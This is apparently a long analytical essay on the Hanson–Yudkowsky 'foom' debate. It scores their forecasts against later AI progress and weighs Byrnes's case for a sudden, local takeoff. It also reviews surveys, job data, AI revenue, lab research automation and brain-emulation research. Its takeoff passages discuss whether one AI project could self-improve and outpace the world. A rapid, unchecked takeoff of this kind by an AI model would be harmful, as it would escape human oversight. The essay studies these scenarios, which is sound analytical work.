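1a3orn judged that Hanson did a little better overall. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a hand-built store of facts, and on AI arriving before ems. Hanson did better on computing power and on two questions about sharing. Whether AI needs human knowledge, and how many insights it needs, seemed too open to interpretation to call. 1a3orn warned that the sample was small, that they might have missed important statements by skimming, and that weighting the questions differently could produce a tie or a clear win for Hanson.

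The result also depends on how one divides the questions. Suppose each clear call doubles the odds on the winner's view. Three calls for Hanson and two for Yudkowsky then put the odds at 2 to 1 in Hanson's favor. But the two questions about sharing are nearly the same, and if they count as one, the odds are even.

### Hanson's hopes for Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984, after his work on Eurisko. He had concluded that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, which Hanson found plausible. Lenat's staff entered facts by hand in a logical form, such as linking "Bob" to "engineer" with the relation "works as", and a program combined the facts into chains of reasoning. In December 2008 Hanson praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. He did not expect it to produce human-level AI soon, because it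 contained only a small fraction of common sense.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge of the real world. He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still represent the number four, but he thought it would contain no information about engineers.

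Hanson argued in a comment on his own post that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use random human writing, because Cyc was easier to parse. By 2011 he acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. 1a3orn judged that Yudkowsky was clearly right on this point, and that judgment still holds, since the leading models of 2026 learn from ordinary text and don't need Cyc.

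Yudkowsky's test proves less than it seems to, however. A reader replied in 2008 that a large enough web of relations may have only one interpretation that fits, just as a long coded message usually has only one sensible decoding. Language models also receive each token as an arbitrary number, and they learn how to use it from the tokens around it. Hanson picked the wrong project, but Lenat's belief that an AI needs to know a great deal has held up better than his method of supplying the knowledge.

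### Computing power and algorithms

Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than better hardware. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. He did not expect a large organization to build the first advanced AI on huge amounts of hardware, but he did not rule it out. Hanson wrote that AI successes come "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously".

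1a3orn judged Yudkowsky quite wrong about what may be the central trend in recent AI, the growth in computing power used for training. The deep-learning boom dates from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Its programmers used graphics chips (GPUs), which let them train a far larger network than before in about a week. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months, a 65,000-fold increase.

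Some readers thought this verdict too harsh. One pointed out that a laptop can run a fairly good language model, so thinking may take little computing power even if training takes a lot. 1a3orn answered that models of that size are much worse than the best ones, and that a machine unable to train a model can't do the long-term learning that intelligence requires. Another reader imagined sending today's research papers back to 2008 without today's chips, and thought researchers would have made a lot of progress with the computers they had. Nobody can test this, and even if the reader is right, researchers may have needed large computers to discover which algorithms work.

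Yudkowsky later told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that the reliance on huge computing power reflected the researchers' limitations rather than a basic fact about computer science. That may be true, but it is a weak defense of a forecast about how AI would actually develop.

In 2026, estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to sixtyfold, largely because they include different things. Comparing two training methods on the same data isolates the effect of the method. Measuring how little compute a new model needs to match an old one also counts gains from better data and from imitating stronger models.

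The range matters a great deal for Yudkowsky's scenario. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 times as much computing power as one person can afford. Algorithms alone would take more than ten years to close the gap if they improved threefold a year, but less than three years if they improved sixtyfold. Neither rate is safe to extrapolate that far, since the gains seem to be larger for the biggest models. Hanson was right about how the field advanced, but at the upper end of the range, projects with little hardware could soon repeat what the leaders had done.

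### AlphaGo Zero and the need for human knowledge

Hanson imagined people with somewhat better-designed brains starting over in a forest to show how much an AI would need inherited knowledge. He argued that the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of its accumulated culture. Yudkowsky thought a mind with the right architecture could skip most of this inheritance.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, claimed that AlphaGo Zero, a program Google DeepMind had just announced, supported his side of the debate. The program started with the rules of the board game Go and no human games. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program explored where they might lead. DeepMind then trained the network on the results, so it suggested better moves in its next games against itself. After three days it was better than any human.

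AlphaGo Zero did without the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky added that a single laboratory had built the program, without the market of specialized suppliers that he thought Hanson's view required. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, and this did not require an AI that improved its own design. He admitted that he had not predicted this and had lost money betting that progress would be slower. In his view, reality had been more extreme than his own position in the debate.

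Hanson replied that narrow tools had often made rapid progress. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and a simple statistical method such as linear regression finds patterns that no person could. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive tool of this kind, but said that most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, and that managing the complexity is usually the main difficulty. He argued that one more simple tool was little evidence on the question under debate, which was whether one system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy.

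This is a good reply about Go, where the rules are fixed and a program can play as many games as needed. It is weaker as a general defense, because a long enough series of simple tools would eventually count against Hanson. He agreed that it would be relevant evidence if AI systems steadily became more capable without becoming more complex.

1a3orn counted AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky but gave more weight to later systems. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information, needed human games to start its training. GPT-4 and similar models learned from a large part of all human writing, and the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model listed more contributors for data than for architecture.

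Developers in 2026 still train models on human writing first. They then train them further through trial and error on tasks such as mathematics, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned. Human knowledge has so far been the practical route to general ability, but it is unclear whether it is necessary. A model that has absorbed human knowledge might no longer depend on people for further knowledge.

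### What GPT-3 showed, and who predicted it

Yudkowsky also claimed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as evidence for his side. He told Ngo that Hanson had expected AIs to need separate training in many domains, while Yudkowsky had argued that people design cars without a special part of the brain for it. GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalized more widely than he had expected.

1a3orn searched the collection for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find this argument. The collection does contain his argument that an AI biologist could learn other jobs, but that predicts breadth and doesn't predict that a simple architecture would be enough, so 1a3orn did not give him the point. He may still have made the argument, because the collection includes only some of the original debate's comments.

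GPT-3 counts against Hanson's picture of AI as an accumulation of separate tools and supports Yudkowsky on generality. But it also supports Hanson on the importance of hardware. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. A scorer who cites GPT-3 on only one of these questions will get a one-sided answer.

### A few deep insights or many small ones

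Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and said that one or two might be enough. Hanson expected progress to come mostly from small insights and called powerful architectural insights "quite rare".

1a3orn found that the answer depends on what one counts. Hanson looks right about how much work progress takes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Yudkowsky looks better on whether the finished design is simple. One critic of 1a3orn's review expected that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4 with very simple code, and that at most two concrete insights would then explain the improvement over GPT-3. On this view, the first system to reach a new level contains many clumsy fixes that later prove unnecessary.

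By 2026, neither count had become much clearer. The transformer was a large insight, and training models to reason at length may be another, but engineers have also made many smaller improvements. The dispute about locality depends less on the number of insights than on who can use them, and Google's competitors soon adopted the transformer.

### Scoring with hindsight

The reviewer and the critics knew how events had turned out, so they could easily mistake a vague old sentence for a successful prediction. Their memories of what people expected can also be wrong. Yudkowsky later recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, a 20 percent chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reader who checked two forecasting websites found forecasts of about 65 percent from just before the match. If those were the forecasts Yudkowsky was recalling, the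 result was much less surprising than he remembered.

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about whose prediction it supports. 1a3orn gave Hanson a clear win on sharing, but one well-informed reader thought developers' habit of retraining models from scratch favored Yudkowsky. Another reader compared such predictions to astrology, because people were still arguing over what they meant after the outcome was known.

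The questions are not independent, because the success of large neural networks affected the scores on computing power, human knowledge and insights. Three results that each favored Hanson by 2 to 1 would together favor him by 8 to 1 if they were independent, but might favor him by little more than 2 to 1 if they were all consequences of one development.

Retrospective scoring is still useful for finding specific mistakes. Hanson was wrong about who would use Cyc, and Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms was a poor guide to the next fifteen years. Each mistake is a reason to distrust the argument behind it, but a narrow lead on a few such questions is weak evidence about the chance of a local explosion. Forecasts with dates and probabilities would help more. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano tried to find some in 2021. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable trend, and Yudkowsky asked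 him to write out his view of the next five years instead.

### A test that may still lie ahead

Most of the review's evidence comes from systems that need enormous amounts of data and hardware. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI. Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modeled on the brain, thinks there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His main evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million similar units. A small genome holds the instructions for building it, and the same design let people invent farming, science and rockets.

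Byrnes thinks language models lack this core and make up for it with computing power and engineering. He guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level AI of the new kind from scratch. He thinks going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* assumes millions. He therefore expects a sudden, local takeoff even if the AI never redesigns itself. If he is right, the verdicts on computing power and human knowledge apply only to the current kind of AI.

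Byrnes's critics reply that weaker versions of the new design should appear first. Developers could run them on large computers or combine them with language models, and would probably have AI that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one GPU. The critics also argue that evolution built the brain in steps that each had to be useful, which suggests that partial versions can work. Even simple ideas can take a long time to develop. One critic thought a 30-page guide could explain most of what makes modern language models work, yet researchers took years to discover it. Byrnes answers that early versions would do nothing that language models could not already do, so nobody would notice the new design until it was almost finished.

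Byrnes does not argue in the essay for his premise that language models will never reach superintelligence, and he says the world will probably find out soon. Language models have become much more capable since he wrote it, which is some evidence against the premise. His example of what they cannot do is found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. No developer has reported a model that has done this.

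Even if Byrnes is right about the technology, one project might not get far ahead. He expects the key research to come from people who publish their experiments openly, and thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI once the method was known. Thirty person-years of work would take ten researchers three years, long enough for others to read the same papers.

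## Surveys, job data and output figures on the pace of change

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson relied on his own informal survey of AI researchers to estimate that human-level AI was centuries away. He and Keller Scholl of the Pardee RAND Graduate School later looked for signs of an automation revolution in two decades of American job data and found none. Both the survey and the job data predate the wide use of language models.

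### Asking researchers how far they had come

The survey began in 2012 at a conference on AI and probability. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw there was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Judges rated 27 percent of the sentences true and thought 8 percent described an important event. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his old field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability since the early 1990s, and that progress had not sped up. A few colleagues at the conference roughly agreed.

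Over the next five years Hanson put the question to experts he met at talks and workshops. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* names fourteen of them. Their answers ranged from less than half a percent, for programs that explain themselves in terms people can understand, to 20 percent for natural language. In constraint satisfaction, which includes problems such as fitting classes into a timetable, computers had reached human level twenty years earlier. He asked people to judge each field as researchers had defined it at the start of the period, so that they would not just pick areas where progress had turned out well.

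If a field covers 5 percent of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years at that rate, of which 380 remain. At 10 percent, 180 years remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps a great many centuries.

The calculation assumes a constant pace, but the later answers he collected cast doubt on that. The last three people who commented on the trend, in 2015 and 2016, all said that progress had sped up within the previous five years. If a field covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years and its pace then doubled every decade, it would cover the rest in about 48 years instead of 380. Distance to human ability also has no agreed unit, so two experts who say "5 percent" may mean quite different things.

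AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests other reasons for caution. The sample was small, Hanson collected the answers in conversation, and they matched what he already believed. But he may have been right to ask about past progress, because people asked directly when a project will be finished tend to be too optimistic.

A larger survey in 2016 provides a check on the method. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, projecting all the answers forward gives human-level AI in 36 years. Using only researchers with at least twenty years in their subfield gives 142 years, much closer to Hanson's result. Newer researchers may have given higher rates because they had seen only the recent, faster years. In the larger survey, 67 percent reported acceleration, compared with 44 percent of those who answered that question for Hanson.

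The survey's forecast for language has held up badly. Claire Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20 percent was the most optimistic Hanson received for a field that had not already reached human level, yet it still implied that language systems would not match human ability until the 2090s. That date is hard to defend given the language models of 2026. One reason for the error may be that the method treats each subfield's progress as separate, whereas the transformer advanced language, vision and speech together.

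### Twenty years of job ratings

Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, used O*NET, a US government database of occupations. It gave them 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019, along with ratings of 251 other job features. They reasoned that a new kind of automation should affect new kinds of jobs. If machine learning were replacing older machinery, for example, jobs that involve recognizing images or reading documents should become more automated.

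They first tried to predict each job's automation from its pay, its total employment and two published scores of how vulnerable jobs were to future automation. These four measures accounted for about 15 percent of the variation between jobs. The 25 most useful features in the database accounted for about 55 percent, and adding the four measures to them improved the prediction little. The strongest predictor was whether equipment set the pace of the work, a feature that old assembly lines share with recent automation. The best predictors did not change over the twenty years.

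Hanson's post *Automation: So Far, Business As Usual* also reports no significant change in average automation levels. Jobs had, however, become more suitable for automation, by enough to raise automation levels by about a third of a standard deviation. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, a post about the version published in Economics Letters, Hanson suggested that automating one task makes the tasks around it easier to automate. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose pay or workers.

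The finding about average automation levels is the least secure. An expert who called a job highly automated in 1999 might have called the same job moderately automated in 2019, having seen better machines since. Scholl and Hanson accepted that automation could have increased greatly without appearing in the ratings. The data also include fewer than two reports per job over twenty years, which makes change hard to measure. O*NET updates only about a hundred occupations a year, so a sudden shift could take years to show up.

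Even so, their account of the period looks right. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics used employment counts instead of ratings to track occupations that other writers had called at risk, and found little sign that job losses had accelerated since 1999. In October 2019, a presidential debate moderator cited a study's claim that automation could eliminate a quarter of American jobs within ten years, but seven years later nothing on that scale has happened.

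Scholl and Hanson went too far when they concluded that workers have little to fear even if an automation revolution comes. Their twenty years of data cover machines that took over parts of jobs and left people to do the rest. In Hanson's own growth model, such machines raise wages, and wages collapse only once machines can do everything a worker does. The data cannot show what would happen at that point.

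### A faster pace since 2024

AI ability has risen much faster since then than either study would have suggested. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, it put this length at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. By May 2026 it had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that people can solve, ARC Prize reported a best score of half a percent in March 2026 and 62.7 percent in September. These tests have clear goals, however, and much paid work is harder to score.

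In 1983, impressive demonstrations convinced Hanson that AI must be close to human level, so he left graduate school for Silicon Valley. He has long since come to distrust such demonstrations. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was still news, he concluded that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". He gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI, was fairly sure it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it.

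In May 2025 Hanson added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying that Scholl had told him five more years of data hardly changed their results. The note gave no figures, and those data probably miss most of the recent gains. Hanson's posts from late September 2026 were mostly about culture and morality, so they do not show whether he has changed his estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

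Hanson's preferred indicator was AI's share of what the world economy pays people, machines, computers and AI for their contributions. He said this share was very low and rising very slowly, and that he would start to worry about AI displacing people once it became high. This fits his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, in which he said progress was unlikely to come in large enough jumps for human-level AI to arrive without much warning.

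AI's share is still low, but it is no longer rising slowly. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. If workers worldwide earn roughly $60 trillion a year, the two companies' combined revenue is about 0.2 percent of that. It would reach 10 percent of today's world pay in about 21 years if it grew 20 percent a year, and in less than four years if it tripled every year.

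Recent growth has been closer to the faster case. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts OpenAI's revenue growth in 2025 at 200 to 300 percent and reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in a single quarter of 2026. At the latter pace, a company's revenue would grow 81-fold in a year. No company can sustain that for long, and revenue is an imperfect measure of what AI earns because some of it pays for chips, electricity and staff. But anyone who adopted Hanson's indicator should now be less confident that human-level AI is more than a century away.

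### Inside the laboratories

The largest reported changes are in AI companies' own work. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. It also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

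Those findings are compatible. If AI did a share f of the work instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, research would speed up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

If AI does 26 percent of the work, the speed-up is only 1.35 times, and the real gain could be smaller because people have to check what the AI does. The speed-up reaches 2 times when AI does half the work, 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end, when people have only a few jobs left. These figures assume that those jobs take as long as before and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, limits the pace.

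OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Outside evidence is scarcer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), describes two trials in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a general rate, but they suggest that AI agents have improved faster at writing code than at deciding what the results mean.

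Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that the economist Anton Korinek thinks fully automated AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. That scenario requires full automation, which is a long way from 26 percent. Korinek now leads research at Anthropic, so he is not a disinterested observer of how close the company is to full automation.

### In the wider economy

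Use of AI outside the laboratories is growing more slowly. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 percent in the eight months to July 2026, according to Census Bureau survey data reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. This measure counts a firm that uses AI a little the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it, so it could miss large changes inside firms.

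Software is a useful place to look for the missing output because AI is unusually good at writing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find customers, which apparently limited how much of the extra coding led to releases and downloads.

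Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, uses the term "weak links" for tasks that people still do slowly and that hold back the whole economy because other tasks depend on them. If AI did a tenth of all work at no cost and the people it freed moved to the other nine-tenths, output would rise by 11 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add about one percentage point to yearly growth. American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 percent once AI has automated nearly all the weak links, but that this may take decades. He began working for Anthropic after finishing the article.

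The economist Luis Garicano also expects weak links to limit growth, although he thinks AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. For example, he says in Yascha Mounk's interview, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI might propose any number of compounds for cancer drugs, but each would still need years of clinical trials. He adds that AI has so far complemented workers more than it has replaced them, and that employment of translators and programmers has not fallen much.

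Younger workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread displacement. Firms can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss experienced staff, so a small effect on total employment does not rule out a larger one later.

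Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Hanson similarly expects automation to replace one kind of job at a time. But Narayanan says his view of AI as a normal technology does not cover a break in the trend, such as recursive self-improvement.

### What each view predicts

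Hanson's picture requires the gains to spread to the AI companies' customers and suppliers, and there are some signs of this. Unlike the secretive UberTool, the leading laboratories sell their models to anyone who will pay. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips they use, reported in August 2026 that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year. This is consistent with a new growth mode starting as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, but also with an investment boom that ends without changing the growth rate.

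In Yudkowsky's picture, most of the economy could change very little until late. An AI that became able to improve itself without human help could advance rapidly before firms had learned to use its predecessors, and clinical trials or slow customers would not hold back research on its own software. He would therefore expect slow output growth, but growth would also be slow if AI progress soon leveled off. If Hanson and Yudkowsky would each have given slow growth in 2026 a 90 percent chance, observing it does not favor either view over the other.

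A widening gap between AI research and the rest of the economy would not settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky either, because the leading laboratories, which have stayed close to one another so far, might all accelerate together. The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky would be a lasting rise in one laboratory's pace of research that its rivals could not match, especially if it came from better models rather than more chips, since that would suggest the laboratory had met the condition for self-sustaining growth. Faster output growth in many industries, with rival laboratories keeping up, would most support Hanson. Outsiders can check output and revenue in public figures, but they still depend mostly on what a laboratory chooses to report about its pace of research.

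## Brain emulation, and language models as imitations of people

Hanson guessed in 2008 that brain emulations would arrive before directly programmed AI, and so far he has been wrong. Companies sell general-purpose AI systems that write software and answer scientific questions, while nobody has yet emulated a fruit fly's brain. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats this as a small point in Yudkowsky's favor, because both men allowed for a very wide range of dates and Hanson thought emulations only slightly more likely to come first.

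Hanson's dates for emulation, roughly 2028 to 2068, may still turn out right. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. But by then other machines may have taken over much of the work Hanson expected ems to do. *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, an undated essay, argues that once people can build intelligent machines in other ways, few will care about copying the brain, just as few engineers care about aeroplanes with flapping wings.

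### Scanning a brain

An em needs a scan of one person's brain, models of how each kind of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and enough computing power to run the result. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a plan for this in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They add recordings from living brains to the requirements, because a wiring map shows which cells connect but not how strongly each one responds. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

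Researchers currently have to destroy a brain to map its wiring in full. They preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published a map of a whole adult fruit-fly brain. It contains 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. People spent about 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing, as Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

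A year later, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) described a cubic millimeter of a mouse's brain containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. People have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of these neurons. The table compares these maps with the brains they come from, mostly using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

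| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, from about ten animals | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter, about 120,000 neurons | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, about 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully corrected | Tiny samples, in hospital patients |

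Brain mapping has become much cheaper. The first roundworm map, finished in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent maps of young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The price would have to fall to just over a dollar per neuron for one human scan to cost even $100 billion.

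The cost of mapping a brain may fall a lot, because most of it pays for people to check the software's work. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate for the mouse brain of $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for correcting the software's errors. Better software has since made the two costs similar for small pieces of mammal brain. AI is therefore helping to advance brain emulation, but AI progress also gives investors less reason to fund it.

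### What a simulated fly can do

A wiring map does nothing until someone adds a model of the cells. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried almost the simplest model possible on 127,400 fly neurons. Each neuron has a voltage that leaks back to its resting level. When the neuron fires, it changes the voltage of every neuron it connects to:

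change in voltage = s · n · w

Here n is the number of connections between the two neurons, s is +1 if the first excites the second and −1 if it inhibits it, and w is the effect of a single connection. A neuron fires when it reaches a threshold. The team took n from the map, s from software that predicts each neuron's chemical signals, and most other values from earlier experiments. They adjusted only w, which is the same everywhere in the brain.

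When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the fly's mouthparts toward food. This happened in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 runs with the connection strengths shuffled, which is good evidence that the wiring map holds useful information.

The team also used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its mouthparts, then tested the predictions in live flies by using light to switch on one type at a time. Ten of the 11 types predicted to cause the movement did so, as did 4 of the 95 types predicted not to. The predictions were 95 percent accurate, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been 87 percent accurate. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that caused the movement.

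The model's mistakes show what the map leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect, whereas in a real brain it can inhibit a second inhibitory neuron and so allow others to fire. The model also cannot learn and lacks the slower chemical signals that make a hungry fly respond differently from a full one, and an em with those two limits would be of little use as a worker.

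In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a virtual body with 87 joints. The virtual fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae when simulated dust lands on them, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the walking comes from controllers outside the brain model, which had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. A few of the model's output neurons steer these controllers. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body, and the fly's simulated eyes have almost no effect on its behavior.

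Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed why a realistic video is weak evidence. Her team connected a model of the roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between them. The worm's wiring made the fly walk. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that Eon's fly was not a complete copy. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests that a better test would be to check the simulated brain for activity known from real flies, such as the signal that tracks which way the fly is facing.

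More demonstrations followed the release of a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes the map, which includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the legs and wings. The map could therefore eventually replace some of the hand-made links. By September 2026 people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked at the code he could find and concluded that most of these flies do not really sense and respond. The one that played the music game Beat Saber had mostly memorized a single track.

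### Would computers be cheap enough?

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Mapping the brain is a bigger obstacle than computing power, since the largest existing map covers less than 0.2 percent of the mouse's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simple models of all 70 million neurons would need about 100 trillion calculations a second, which one modern AI chip can do, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven chips.

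If a human neuron needed no more memory than a mouse neuron, a human brain would fill between 4,500 and 9,000 chips. At $3 an hour for each chip, running one em at human speed would cost $120–240 million a year. A more detailed model of each cell would cost more.

Hanson had conceded that a late breakthrough in modeling cells could give one group an enormous advantage if computers were already cheap. On these figures, computers are powerful enough to prove that an em works but far too expensive for ems to compete with human workers. Cutting the cost a thousandfold would bring it to between $120,000 and $240,000 a year. If the first savings came as easily as Hanson expected, a breakthrough in modeling could therefore still give its owners a sudden advantage.

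Some people hope that ems could supply large amounts of trusted human thinking while society adjusts to advanced AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether ems could arrive in time. Given the current state of brain mapping and modeling, that would require either a much slower AI transition or a great deal of help from AI.

### Copying what people write

Language models have some of the features that made ems economically important. They learn from human behavior, anyone who has the weights can copy them, and their work requires computing time instead of wages. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* argues that ordinary neural networks can evidently reproduce much of human thinking without being designed like the brain. It proposes training a network structured roughly like the human brain on recordings from brain implants. Such a network would imitate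 more than people's words, but today's implants record from only a tiny part of the brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues would call even a very good language model a simulation. In their terms, a simulation produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes. They imagine a language model trained on one person's diary. It might copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if someone asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would remember the event or find it had forgotten. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

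Hanson's ems are emulations in this strict sense. He discussed imitation through text in a 2017 blog post, "Better Babblers", where he argued that much human talk follows simple patterns about which words go together. He had graded many student essays that showed little more. He expected machines to become good at such "babbling" well before they understood anything deeply. This idea helps explain why fluent text was a poor sign of ability in early language models. It does not explain how later models write working programs, which takes more than learning which words go together.

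Yudkowsky's objection is almost the reverse of Hanson's. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human. The internet probably contains lists that give the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. The writer of such a list could simply multiply 59 by 61, but a model predicting what follows "3,599" must work backward to the two primes. Nobody knows a practical way to do this for numbers hundreds of digits long.

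Ordinary writing has the same imbalance. A nurse who posts on a forum already knows her job, her mood and what she wants to say, while the model has to infer all of this from a few lines. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that human volunteers were worse than even a small version of GPT-3 at guessing the next word or word fragment. Yudkowsky concluded that there is no reason for this kind of training to stop at human ability, and that it would be surprising if the resulting models thought as people do.

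One reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that its argument concerns the training task, whereas people who call language models simulators mean the finished model. When a finished model writes a letter in a nurse's voice, it is imitating her, whatever it had to learn in training. The difficulty of the training task also doesn't show how the model does the parts it can do. It might have learned human ways of thinking because they work well for predicting human writing. Yudkowsky's argument removes a reason for assuming that the models resemble people internally, but only experiments can show how closely they behave like people.

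### How well do language models imitate particular people?

The best-known test is in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer a long social survey as that person would.

The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always give the same answers. They repeated about 81 percent of their answers, and the models matched about 69 percent, which gives a score of 0.85 (69 divided by 81). Models given only facts such as a person's age, sex and politics scored 0.71. The interview therefore closed about half of the gap between the demographic models' score and 1, the score for matching people's answers as often as they repeated them.

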